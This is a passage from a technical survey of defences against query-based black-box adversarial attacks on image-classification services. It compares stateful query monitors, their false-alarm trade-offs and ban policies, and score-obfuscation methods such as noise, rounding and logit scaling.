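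The monitor's threshold was set so that, if someone submitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set in random order, the monitor would flag 0.1% of it. Using 50 neighbours was a compromise. With more neighbours, the threshold can be higher at the same false-alarm rate, which forces an attacker to spread the queries further apart, but the monitor can't flag anything until it has stored that many queries. The threshold rose steeply up to about 50 neighbours and only slowly after that.

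Ordinary attacks don't come close to evading the monitor. If it used plain pixel distance, the threshold for the same false-alarm rate would be 5.07. The queries that label-only NES sends around a point on CIFAR-10 lie only 0.032 away on average, about 1/160 of that threshold. When the researchers made the noise 64 times larger, near the limit at which the attack still worked reasonably often, the distance rose to 2.32, still less than half the threshold.

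They then ran two label-only attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, each targeting a randomly chosen wrong class with a maximum change of 0.05. They let the attacks continue after each flag to count how many flags an attacker would trigger before succeeding.

| Attack | Average queries | Average flags | Queries per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only NES | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary attack | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |

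The monitor empties the store after each flag and has to collect 50 new queries before it can flag another, so it can flag at most one query in every 51. The attacks therefore triggered it at almost every opportunity. The totals of 6,377 and 288 mainly reflect how long the attacks were, so they don't show that the monitor was better at detecting NES than at detecting the boundary attack.

These experiments covered only services that return labels. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues warn that their scheme doesn't carry over to services that return scores, because an attacker who knows about the monitor can measure scores at points further away and extrapolate. Li and colleagues later ran the monitor against ordinary score-based attacks. It first flagged NES after an average of 52 queries and ECO after 53, and it flagged 1.8% of each attack's queries.

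The monitor can flag at most one query in 51, or 1.96%, so this 1.8% was again close to its maximum, although Li and colleagues present it as poor coverage. Their test does show that the design depends on cancelling accounts. When the service only rejected flagged queries and answered the rest, 97% of NES attacks and 78% of ECO attacks still succeeded.

### Comparing each query with everyone's past queries

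To reject nearly all of an attack's queries, a monitor has to keep its stored queries after it flags one, and compare each new query with a long history of earlier ones. Comparing raw images would be too slow. Li and colleagues found that comparing one ImageNet photograph with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes. Blacklight instead replaces each image with a fingerprint that a computer can look up almost immediately.

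1. Round every pixel value, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, in steps of 50.
2. Lay the rounded values out in one long line and slide a window along it, one value at a time. The window covers 20 values for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet.
3. Put each window's contents through a one-way hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random and doesn't reveal the input. A secret ingredient, the salt, prevents outsiders from computing the same numbers.
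4. Sort these numbers and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 of its 50 numbers with any earlier fingerprint.

Changing a single value in a window changes its hash completely, so the method only works if many windows stay the same despite the attacker's changes. The rounding makes this likely for small probes. NES noise of 0.001 is about a quarter of one unit on the 0-to-255 scale. If pixel values are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, the noise moves about 0.4% of them across a boundary. About four in five windows of 50 values then stay the same, so two fingerprints share about 40 of their 50 numbers. Square Attack changes values by much more, but only inside one square. Even its largest square on an Inception-v3 input touches fewer than 10% of the windows.

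Blacklight keeps fingerprints of all customers' queries in one store, so spreading an attack's queries over several accounts doesn't hide them. It can check a query against 100,000 earlier fingerprints in a few milliseconds, and a million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes. The service rejects any query that Blacklight flags, and it clears the store about once a day.

Li and colleagues tested five targeted attacks on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The false-alarm rate on the test images was below 0.1%. These are the ImageNet results, which include HopSkipJump, a label-only attack that follows the decision boundary.

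| Attack | What the attacker sees | Share of queries flagged | Average queries until the first flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 97.6% | 3 |
| ECO | Scores | 99.9% | 2 |
| Label-only NES | Label | 95.2% | 6 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 98.3% | 7 |
| Boundary attack | Label | 94.9% | 48 |

When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack on any of the four datasets succeeded within 100,000 queries. An attacker who gets no answer to 98% of the probes can't compare their confidence scores, so the gradient estimate hardly improves.

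A monitor can also use a learned encoder to search a shared store, if the encoder is good enough for a single close match to count as evidence. In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the image encoder of CLIP, a large model trained to match pictures with captions, by training 20 extra input vectors. They trained the encoder to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar encodings, and to give other photographs different ones. They then repeated this with adversarial versions of the same photographs, so that small changes designed to mislead the encoder would have less effect.

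AdvQDet flags a query if the cosine similarity between its encoding and any stored encoding exceeds 0.95 for small images or 0.9 for large ones. The researchers suggest returning the stored answer for the earlier image instead of rejecting the query. The attacker then learns nothing new, while an honest customer who uploads the same picture twice gets the same answer. Searching a million stored encodings took about 8 milliseconds on one graphics card.

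One evaluation tested three monitors, AdvQDet, Blacklight and PIHA, against seven attacks on five image collections. The attacks included the score-based NES, Square Attack and ZOO. None of the seven succeeded against AdvQDet, which needed 2.66 queries on average to detect an attack. Blacklight needed 27.12, but almost all of the difference came from label-only attacks, especially the boundary attack on large images. Against the score-based attacks, Blacklight was about as fast as AdvQDet and also reduced success to zero on every collection. Both flagged Square Attack and ZOO at the second query, the first that can be compared with an earlier one. PIHA was weaker, and Square Attack succeeded against it on 7% to 30% of images.

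The main results for AdvQDet don't include a false-alarm rate, which makes them hard to compare with the others. A monitor can always detect attacks sooner if it accepts more false alarms.

### Looking at the whole sequence

When a monitor judges each query by its closest match, two photographs that happen to look alike can cause a false alarm. Three later designs use what a longer series of queries has in common.

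*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the earlier query it most resembles, unless the similarity is low. It measures similarity with PIHA's hashes. An honest query usually stays unlinked or joins a small, random group. An attack forms a large branching structure because it sends many probes around one image, then moves to a new image and probes again.

The monitor scores each connected group of queries by summing the similarities along its links, so the score rises with both the number of queries and their similarity. A statistical test flags groups with unusually high scores. A second neural network, trained on graphs from attacks and legitimate traffic, examines the shape of each flagged group to remove false alarms. To save memory, the monitor moves the least suspicious groups to disk, and it clears everything after 24 hours.

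Across six attacks and four image collections, this method flagged 96% of attack queries on average, compared with 71% for Blacklight and 77% for PIHA. Its average false-alarm rate was 0.04%, compared with 0.77% for Blacklight and 0.17% for PIHA. Most of Blacklight's false-alarm average came from one test with handwritten digits, where the rate was 13%. In the other 23 tests it was never above 0.14%.

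The improvement in coverage again came from label-only attacks. On the two score-based attacks in the comparison, NES and Square Attack, query provenance analysis flagged 95% to 100% of queries and Blacklight flagged 97% to 99%. On the label-only boundary attack, Blacklight flagged only 3% of queries on ImageNet, although its developers had measured 94.9%. The later test used an untargeted attack and the earlier one a targeted attack, which may explain part of the gap. Blacklight's results for score-based attacks are much more consistent between the two papers.

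Park and colleagues ignore how similar the images are and look at the direction of the change from each query to the next. If $x_{i-2}$, $x_{i-1}$ and $x_i$ are three consecutive queries, their monitor computes the cosine of the angle between the two changes:

$$\cos\angle(\delta_{i-1}, \delta_i), \qquad \delta_i = x_i - x_{i-1}$$

For NES, this number can be worked out in advance. The attacker probes along a random direction $u_1$, then along its opposite, then along a new direction $u_2$. The first change is $-2\sigma u_1$ and the second is $\sigma(u_1 + u_2)$. Random directions in so many dimensions have almost the same length and are almost perpendicular, so

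$$\cos\angle(\delta_{i-1}, \delta_i) \approx \frac{-2\sigma^2\|u_1\|^2}{2\sigma\|u_1\| \cdot \sigma\sqrt{2}\,\|u_1\|} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.7071$$

This cosine of about −0.71 corresponds to an angle of 135 degrees, and it doesn't depend on the image, the classifier or the size of the noise. HopSkipJump draws a new direction for every probe instead of using opposite pairs, so its cosine is −0.5. Cosines from honest users' queries vary much more.

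The monitor collects the last 256 cosines in a histogram, and a small neural network checks whether the histogram looks like normal traffic or one of six known attacks. After training on attacks against CIFAR-10 classifiers, it detected NES and SimBA, the two score-based attacks among the six, at every checkpoint on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The lowest detection rate for any of the six was 99.42%. It also detected two label-only attacks it had not been trained on.

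This monitor raised fewer false alarms than Blacklight or PIHA on the benign images described above. It flagged 0.03% of the ImageNet photographs, none of the street scenes and 1.29% of the aerial footage, but 17.99% of the most similar film frames, possibly because frames of a nearly motionless scene differ mostly by random camera noise. Three noisy copies of the same image would give a cosine of about −0.5, as HopSkipJump does.

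The cosine also depends on which queries are adjacent. If other customers' images arrive between the probes, the pattern disappears, so a busy service would first have to separate the traffic into streams. Park and colleagues describe an extra filter that, before the monitor computes the cosines, removes queries unlike any recent one.

Lee and colleagues use the scores that the service computes for each query, which it has even if it returns only labels. As a score-based attack pushes the correct class's score down, the scores follow a trend. The researchers expected the scores of security-camera stills to vary without a trend.

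Their monitor first groups similar queries, using a method like Blacklight's but with coarser, partly random rounding. Once a group contains 15 queries, the monitor takes the class predicted for the first query and lists that class's score for each query in order. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether the scores are correlated with earlier scores in the list. The test returns a p-value, the probability of seeing correlations at least this strong if the scores were actually uncorrelated. The monitor flags the group if the p-value is below 0.025.

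The researchers chose this threshold using Square Attack. With 15 queries per sequence, the threshold detected every attack and flagged 2% of the sequences of random photographs. In a later comparison, they gave the complete monitor 100 attack sequences for each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, drawn from five attacks including the score-based Square Attack and SimBA. The monitor flagged all of them and none of the 600 benign sequences, which consisted of random photographs, noisy copies of one image and successive camera stills.

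This is the best result on honest near-copies among these monitors, but it may not hold for other footage. If a car drives slowly towards a camera, the score for "car" may rise steadily from frame to frame, and the test would find a correlation there too. This didn't happen in Lee and colleagues' camera stills, but their result doesn't show how often it would happen in a film or a video call.

### Results on score-based attacks

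The table covers only the score-based attacks in each paper, except where only a combined figure for all attacks is available. The results come from different classifiers and attack settings, so small differences mean little. The attack results for the 2019 monitor come from Li and colleagues' later test of it.

| Monitor | Score-based attacks tested | Result | Queries until the first flag | False alarms on ordinary photographs |
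|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | NES, ECO | 1.8% of queries flagged, of a possible 1.96% | 52–53 | set to 0.1% |
| Blacklight | NES, ECO | 98–100% of queries flagged | 2–3 | below 0.1% |
| Query provenance analysis | NES, Square Attack | 95–100% of queries flagged | 18–20 | 0–0.16% |
| AdvQDet | NES, Square Attack, ZOO | no attack succeeded | 2–5 | not in the main results |
| Park and colleagues | NES, SimBA | detected at 100% of checkpoints | 258 to fill the histogram | 0–0.03% |
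| Lee and colleagues | Square Attack, SimBA | all attack sequences flagged | 20–45, averaged over all attacks | none of 200 sequences |

In 2020, Blacklight already detected score-based attacks that don't try to hide so well that little improvement was possible. Later monitors mainly improve the detection of label-only attacks or reduce false alarms on footage. Those that examine a whole sequence of queries also need more queries before they can decide, which matters most against Square Attack.

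On an undefended ResNet-50 with a maximum change of 0.05, Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries, so a monitor that needs 18 would be too late for more than half of those photographs. Query provenance analysis looks better in its own ImageNet test, but that test used a Euclidean bound, under which Square Attack is slower and took 346 queries on average. A monitor that compares pairs of images can react at the second query, before the attacker has learned much from the scores.

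## How far can a query monitor be relied on?

A query monitor works best against a long attack by someone who doesn't know about it, on a service whose honest customers rarely send near-identical queries. Short attacks leave it little evidence, adaptive attackers have evaded it, and a transfer attack may give it nothing to detect. If attacks are rare, most of its flags will be false, so its usefulness depends heavily on how the service responds to them.

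### Catching attacks and flagging customers

A service can set a monitor's similarity threshold to catch more attacks or to raise fewer false alarms. Li and colleagues, who developed Blacklight, lowered its threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15 in a test on CIFAR-10, and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.0% to 0.74%. When the perturbation bound was four times the usual one, the lower threshold raised detection of boundary attacks from 40% to 95% but did not improve detection of HopSkipJump attacks.

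Lee and colleagues mixed ordinary photographs and camera stills with the first 50 queries of each of 20 attacks, then tuned Blacklight in the opposite direction, until it raised no false alarms. The share of attack queries it caught, averaged over five kinds of attack, fell from 97% to 67% on CIFAR-10 and from 91% to 54% on ImageNet.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived a formal limit on how good this trade-off can be. Their monitor converts each image to a list of features and flags a query if its features lie within a distance $\tau$ of an earlier query's. They assume that, for any two images, the distance between their features is between $K_L$ and $K_U$ times the distance between the images.

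1. If the monitor catches a probe, the probe lies within $\tau/K_L$ of the image it started from.
2. Any two honest images closer than $\tau/K_U$ cause a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is $F$, at least a share $1-F$ of honest pairs must therefore lie further apart than that.
3. If honest images are a distance $M$ apart on average, at most a share $MK_U/\tau$ of pairs can lie further apart than $\tau/K_U$. This is Markov's inequality, and it means that $\tau$ can't exceed $K_U M/(1-F)$.

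Putting the largest permitted $\tau$ into the first step gives a limit on the detection rate $D$:

$$D \le P\left(\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-F}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the random noise that the attacker adds to make a probe. A lower false-alarm rate shrinks the right-hand side, and so does wider noise.

The formula predicts the correct direction of the effect but is far too loose for setting a threshold. For Inception-v3 inputs, a NES probe lies about 0.52 from the current image, while unrelated photographs lie about 129 apart. At these distances, the formula's limit on the detection rate is 100%, whatever the false-alarm rate. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% reduces the distance in the formula by less than 1%.

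The false-alarm rate in the formula also applies to a single pair of images, whereas a real monitor compares each query with every query in its store. If chance matches are independent, a monitor with a million stored queries needs a pairwise rate of about one in a billion to keep its false-alarm rate per query at 0.1%. A threshold that works in a small test can therefore produce many more false alarms as the store fills up.

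Hooda and colleagues tested two monitors, Blacklight and PIHA, on samples of up to a million images from ImageNet and from TinyImages, the collection that CIFAR-10 comes from. At every noise width they tried, catching more probes meant more false alarms. Wider noise made this trade-off worse for the monitor, but it also gave the attacker a less accurate gradient, and a step along that gradient raised the classifier's loss by less.

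The paper also gives a theorem for this last point, but the theorem can't be right as printed. It implies that when the noise is very small, the length of the estimated gradient stays close to that of the true gradient. By the paper's own definition, the estimate's length shrinks towards zero. The measurements don't depend on the theorem.

### What one flag is worth

If a service answers a million legitimate queries a day and its monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor raises 1,000 false flags a day. Suppose an attacker then runs a single Square Attack of 112 queries, the average on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The 2019 monitor by Chen and colleagues needs 51 queries for each flag, so it flags this attack at most twice. An employee who picks one of the day's 1,002 flags at random has a 0.2% chance of finding the attack. It would take 500 such attacks a day for half the flags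 to be genuine.

A monitor that flags nearly every attack query improves these odds. Blacklight flags 98% of the queries in score-based attacks, and at that rate the same attack would produce about 110 flags, or 10% of the day's total.

The published share of a monitor's flags that are genuine depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test traffic. Li and colleagues tested query provenance analysis on traffic in which one query in 100 belonged to an attack. On average, 98% of its flags were genuine, compared with 77% for Blacklight and 81% for PIHA. But if only one query in 10,000 belonged to an attack, only about 19% of its flags would be genuine, given its average detection rate of 96% and false-alarm rate of 0.04%.

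Counting flags per account helps a great deal, as long as false alarms are spread evenly across accounts. Suppose the million honest queries come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each. Each account would then average 0.1 false flags a day, and the chance that any account gets five or more is below one in 1,000. An account with 110 flags would stand out.

Two flags from the 2019 monitor are much weaker evidence. A customer who sends 1,000 queries a day averages one false flag a day and has a 26% chance of getting two or more on any given day. The service would have to adjust for each account's query volume, and even then two flags are a small sample.

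Customers who send near-copies get most of the false alarms. Li and colleagues also ran the monitors on frames from 100 YouTube videos of people's faces. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames, PIHA 23.66% and query provenance analysis 0.23%. At these rates, an honest customer who submits 1,000 frames would get about 317 flags from Blacklight, nearly three times as many as the attacker in the example, but only two or three from query provenance analysis. Counting flags therefore works for a video service only if the monitor can already tell footage from an attack.

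### Shorter attacks leave less evidence

An attack that uses fewer queries gives the monitor less evidence. A monitor that needs 51 queries per flag could flag a NES attack of 1,406 queries 27 times, but a Square Attack of 74 queries only once.

Blacklight can react at the second query, so it does much better, especially against score-based attacks. But when its developers kept only ten queries from each recorded attack, it caught just 31% of the label-only NES attacks and 48% of the boundary attacks. Query provenance analysis acts only once more than 15 queries are linked, and its developers acknowledge that attacks that finish within ten queries are hard to detect.

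A monitor has the least evidence when an attacker alters only one image. Someone who attacks 50 images from one account, with 112 queries for each, sends 5,600 queries and could trigger the 2019 monitor about 100 times. A service that counts these alerts would notice the attacker, though perhaps only after the first few attacks had succeeded.

### One store per account or one for all

The 2019 monitor keeps a separate store for each account, so it can detect only the part of an attack that passes through a single account. Chen and colleagues accept this limit because they assume that opening an account requires a resource, such as a valid credit card or phone number. Blacklight uses a shared store because its developers assume that attackers control many accounts.

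Recent evidence from an operator favours the second assumption, at least for well-funded attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to copy the abilities of its language model, Claude, by collecting Claude's answers. Anthropic attributes them to the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

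These campaigns show that a determined customer can obtain thousands of accounts, but they were attempts to copy a language model, so they aren't evidence of how often people attack image classifiers. Anthropic connected the accounts through signs such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and has since built tools to detect coordinated activity. An image service could use the same signs to group related accounts and count their flags together, which would be a compromise between a separate store for each account and a single store for all of them.

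A shared store can cause a false alarm when two honest customers upload the same news photograph or product picture, because the second upload matches the first. If each account has its own store, only a customer's own pictures can cause a false alarm.

Storage is cheap in both designs. The 2019 monitor stores 512 bytes per query. Chen and colleagues considered a customer who sends 1,800 queries a minute, which was then the limit for Google's image service. They calculated that keeping 100 hours of those queries, 10.8 million in all, would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost about $0.14 a month. Blacklight's fingerprints take up more space per query but are still cheap to store.

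Searching the store is the harder part. The 2019 monitor's search time grows in proportion to the number of stored queries, so the monitor suits small, separate stores. Blacklight's search time hardly changes as the store grows.

Blacklight's developers measured a delay of a few milliseconds, but later tests found it to be slower. Li and colleagues found that query provenance analysis took 14.5 milliseconds per ImageNet query on average, and that Blacklight took at least three times as long. The monitor by Lee and colleagues took about 5 milliseconds per query on an ordinary processor, partly because it discards older groups of queries when it runs out of space. These delays wouldn't matter much to a customer who uploads a single picture, but they might matter for a service that classifies live video.

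The two designs also raise different privacy concerns. A store per account records what one identifiable customer has submitted. Keeping encodings or hashes instead of pictures, and deleting them early, reduces the risk. A shared store doesn't need to record who sent which picture, because the service can count a flag against an account when it occurs. But if the service refuses a picture that a customer has never sent before, the customer may infer that someone else recently sent nearly the same one.

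### Refusing, banning and waiting

The mildest response is to refuse the flagged query and keep the account open. An honest customer then loses only one answer to a false alarm. With Blacklight, resending the same picture won't get that answer until the service clears its record of past queries.

Refusal protects the classifier only if the monitor flags most of an attack's queries, which the 2019 monitor can't do. Blacklight's developers also considered sending misleading answers to suspected attackers. They decided against it because convincing false answers take more computation, and the service would have to avoid giving real attackers correct answers by mistake.

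Banning an account at its first flag suits a monitor that flags few queries, but every false alarm then bans a legitimate customer. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a customer who sends 100 queries a day has a 95% chance of being wrongly banned within 30 days. Chen and colleagues note that a rate below 0.1% may be necessary in practice, although the rate in some earlier research on detecting adversarial examples was 50 times as high. A service could instead refuse flagged queries and ban only the accounts that accumulate flags.

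An immediate ban also shows the attacker exactly which query triggered the monitor. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before closing the account, or closing accounts only at fixed points. In one of their examples, the service closes a flagged account when its total number of queries reaches the next power of two. If no account sends more than about a million queries, there are only 21 possible closing points, so each ban reveals at most log₂(21) ≈ 4.4 bits of information about the monitor.

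The delay gives the attacker extra queries, which matters most in a short attack. If a new account starts a 112-query attack and gets its first flag at query 51, the service closes the account at query 64, before the attack is finished. If the first flag comes at query 65, the account stays open until query 128, and the attack finishes first. Chen and colleagues also describe closing points only 10% apart, which allow at most 10% more queries but let a ban reveal up to 6.7 bits.

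### Attackers who know about the monitor

Most of these detection rates were measured on attacks that weren't designed to avoid detection. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that adaptive attackers can get past several published monitors, including some whose developers had reported complete protection. Randomising the inputs, for example by cropping and resizing each image, restored some of the protection. It reduced attack success by up to 26.5%, though the usual reduction is probably smaller.

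Chen and colleagues found that their 2019 detector fails against an adaptive attacker when the service returns full scores, so returning them both speeds up the attack and weakens the monitor. They tested only their own detector, and the effect may be larger or smaller for others. A service that doesn't return the scores can still use them for monitoring, as Lee and colleagues do.

### Attacks with nothing to detect

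A transfer attack may use only one query, which leaves the monitor nothing to compare it with. Chen et al. and the Blacklight paper both acknowledge this gap and suggest combining the monitor with a classifier that is harder to fool. They use ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made with several other models.

Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. A simple one-step transfer attack raised an ordinary network's error rate from 7.8% to 73.8%. The specially trained network misclassified 14.4% of images altered in the same way, about the same as its 14.6% error rate on unaltered images. The attack had lost its effect, but the training had nearly doubled the error rate on unaltered images. When Blacklight's developers combined their monitor with this kind of training, a substitute-model attack never succeeded. Both tests used transfer attacks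 from 2017 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

Monitors also can't stop someone who only wants the classifier to make a mistake on any picture. The CIFAR-10 network that Chen and colleagues protected was 92% accurate, so someone submitting unrelated, unaltered photographs can expect an error after about 13 of them.

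## Can noise, rounding or altered scores stop the attack?

Noise, rounding and altered scores make a score-based attack slower and less successful, but no published method stops it. Random noise averages out over enough queries, and rounding hides only small changes in the scores. Several newer defences distort the scores in a fixed pattern that averaging can't remove, but attackers who know the pattern have bypassed some of them. Most of these newer defences also leave the predicted label unchanged, so an attacker can use a label-only attack instead.

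### Choosing a step when the scores contain errors

Suppose each score that the service returns is off by at most $e$. In a central difference, the two errors can add up to $2e$, and dividing by $2h$ leaves an error of up to $e/h$. The method's own error from curvature is about $h^2T/6$, where $T$ is the size of the third derivative. The total error is therefore at most about

$$E(h) = \frac{e}{h} + \frac{h^2}{6}T$$

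A small step magnifies the errors in the scores, and a large step measures the slope over too wide a stretch. Setting the derivative of $E$ to zero gives the best compromise:

$$h^* = \left(\frac{3e}{T}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad E(h^*) = \frac{3e}{2h^*}$$

If the scores become 100 times less precise, the best step becomes 4.6 times larger and the remaining error 22 times larger.

The logistic classifier from the earlier examples returns a score of 0.731. Its true slope along the first coordinate is 0.393, and its third derivative along that coordinate is about 0.28 in size. If the service rounds scores to two decimals, $e$ is 0.005 and the best step is about 0.38.

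| Step | Rounded score after raising | Rounded score after lowering | Estimated slope | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

The smallest step gives no information about the slope, but a step of 0.1 gives a good estimate. It also gives −0.20 and 0.10 for the other two slopes, whose true values are −0.197 and 0.098. Six rounded scores are therefore enough to estimate the whole gradient of this classifier.

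Rounding hinders the attack more on a real network, where changing a single pixel hardly moves the score. If the slopes average 0.0001, changing one value by 0.1 moves the score by 0.00001, which is too small to show at four decimals. An attack like ZOO, which tests one coordinate at a time, would get almost no information about the gradient. Moving all 268,203 values by 0.05 in random directions typically changes the score by about 0.003, which shows up at four decimals but often not at two.

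Rounding also makes the score flat where the classifier is very confident. If a two-class network's logits differ by 12, a service that rounds to two decimals reports 1.00 until the difference falls to about 5.3. Up to that point, the attacker learns no more from the score than from the label. Elsewhere, if the probes' scores spread over several rounding steps, their rounding errors differ and largely average out.

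An 8-bit image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, or about 0.004 on a 0-to-1 scale. Rounding would erase ZOO's step of 0.0001, and NES noise of 0.001 would change only about 5% of the values. Attackers can take larger steps, however. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) rounded every image to 8 bits before classifying it, and Square Attack still cut an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.78% to 0.09% within 2,500 queries.

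### Random noise raises the number of queries

Random noise differs from rounding because the attacker can average it away. Suppose the service adds fresh noise with standard deviation $s$ to each score. If the attacker averages $m$ answers at each of the two points, the standard deviation of the estimated slope is

$$\frac{s}{h\sqrt{2m}}$$

With noise of 0.05 and a step of 0.1, a slope estimate from a single pair of answers has an error of about 0.35, nearly as large as the slope of 0.393. Averaging 25 answers at each point cuts the error to 0.07 but takes 50 queries instead of two. Ten times as much noise requires 100 times as many queries for the same accuracy, so noise increases the number of queries an attacker needs but doesn't remove the information.

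An attacker can use a larger step instead of some of the repeated queries. Tripling the step reduces the error from noise as much as averaging nine answers does, with no extra queries, as long as the curvature stays small.

A service could make the noise depend on the image, so that identical queries always get identical answers. The attacker could then change one pixel value by 1/255 and get a new noisy answer for almost the same image. Whether or not the noise depends on the image, the attacker sends more near-copies, which makes the attack easier for a query monitor to detect.

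### Noise on the input

The simplest of these defences adds noise to the image, so the classifier scores a slightly different image from the one the attacker sent. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, do this with one line of code and no retraining.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) analysed the same idea in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and found that its effect depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's probe. Both are random changes to the pixels, so they move the score roughly in proportion to their sizes. If the service adds noise of 0.01 and a NES probe uses 0.001, the noise moves the score about ten times as much as the probe.

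The attacker can respond to noise with larger probes. When the noise and the probes were both 0.01 in size, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But larger probes measure the slope less accurately. On ImageNet, increasing the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

Qin and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of queries, which grows with

$$\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu} + \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\right)^2$$

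where $\nu$ is the size of the noise and $\mu$ the size of the probe. At a ratio of ten, the bound is about 230 times as high as without noise. However, it is an upper bound, so it says how many queries are enough, not how many the attacker needs. Fu and colleagues make this objection and point out that a guarantee for the defender would require a lower bound.

In practice, NES copes fairly well with input noise because it already averages many probes. *Random Logit Scaling* reports these results with a budget of 10,000 queries and a maximum change of 0.05:

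| Noise added to each pixel value | NES on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | NES on ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5%, 347 queries | 99.3%, 1,406 queries |
| 0.01 | 96.3%, 528 queries | 97.0%, 2,092 queries |
| 0.02 | 88.4%, 927 queries | 83.8%, 2,998 queries |

Square Attack is more vulnerable to noise because each decision rests on a single comparison. If noise makes one image's score look unusually low, the attack keeps that image, and later images may look worse even when they are better. Averaging several answers before each decision helps. When Qin and colleagues tested this with noise of 0.02 and a fixed limit of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers cut Square Attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet. That removed more than half of the failures, although they conclude that averaging has a limited effect.

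Byun and colleagues argue that even unlimited averaging gives the wrong score. Their example is a function that adds up the squares of its inputs. Its true value at zero is zero, but with noise of 0.01 on each of 150,528 inputs, the average answer is about 15. The example is correct, but the error is the same at every point, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one score from another, and the estimated slope is exactly right.

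For a more complicated function, averaging gives the slope of a blurred version. This hinders the attacker less than it might seem, because NES follows a blurred function anyway and the attacker has to fool the noisy classifier that the service runs, not the noiseless one.

The main drawback of input noise is that it lowers accuracy. Byun and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 75.47%, and noise of 0.02 lowered it to 73.91%. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned networks on noisy images so that they could add noise of 0.05 instead of 0.02. When Square Attack was tuned to the defence, this raised its failure rate from 11.6% to 37.8% on CIFAR-10, but only from 10.1% to 14.6% on ImageNet.

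Input noise worked best when combined with adversarial training. Square Attack then failed on 73.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 38.6% of ImageNet images. However, accuracy on unaltered images was only 87.4% for CIFAR-10 and 58.2% for ImageNet, compared with 96.6% and 74.9% for ordinary networks.

A more elaborate method replaces the random noise with a change computed for each image. In *Counter-Samples* (2025), the service uses the classifier's weights to optimise a new version of each submitted image, then returns the classifier's output for that version. Across ten attacks, the attacks' average failure rate rose from 13% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 3.5% to 67.7% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both, but the service has to run an optimisation for every query.

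### Noise and random scaling on the logits

A service can also change the logits after the network computes them. Boundary Defense (2022) adds Gaussian noise to each logit. In the earlier cat photograph, the cat's logit was 4.0 and the fox's was 1.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the fox's logit exceeds the cat's in about 2.4% of answers, so an honest customer sometimes gets the wrong label.

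*Random Logit Scaling* avoids these errors by multiplying all the logits by the same positive factor, drawn at random for each query, for example between 0.5 and 10. This changes the scores but not their order.

| Factor | Cat | Fox | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.708 | 0.175 | 0.117 |
| 1 (true scores) | 0.919 | 0.056 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

In the earlier example, brightening a patch lowered the cat's score from 0.919 to 0.903. An attacker who looks at single answers couldn't tell that change from the random scaling.

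Without averaging, extra queries hardly help against this defence. With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack succeeded on 44.5% of CIFAR-10 images within both 1,000 and 5,000 queries. In a separate test, averaging 100 answers per step raised its success to about 73%, but each success took an average of 2,041 queries, compared with about 115 against the undefended network.

An attacker may do better than averaging by using combinations of scores in which the random factor cancels out. In the cat example, the cat's logit exceeds the fox's by 2.8 and the dog's by 3.6. Scaling multiplies both gaps by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 0.778 whatever the factor is. Brightening the patch lowers the ratio to 0.765, and it reaches zero when the fox's logit equals the cat's.

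An attacker who receives all the scores with enough precision can compute this ratio, which has no randomness in it, from a single answer. The adaptive tests in *Random Logit Scaling* rely on averaging, so they don't show how well the defence would withstand this attack.

### Reversing the trend in the scores

AAA (*Adversarial Attack on Attackers*) alters the scores without randomness. It divides the possible margins between the top two logits into intervals, usually of length 6, and reverses the trend within each interval. In its linear version, an attacker who makes progress by lowering the true margin from 5 to 4 sees it rise from 1 to 2.

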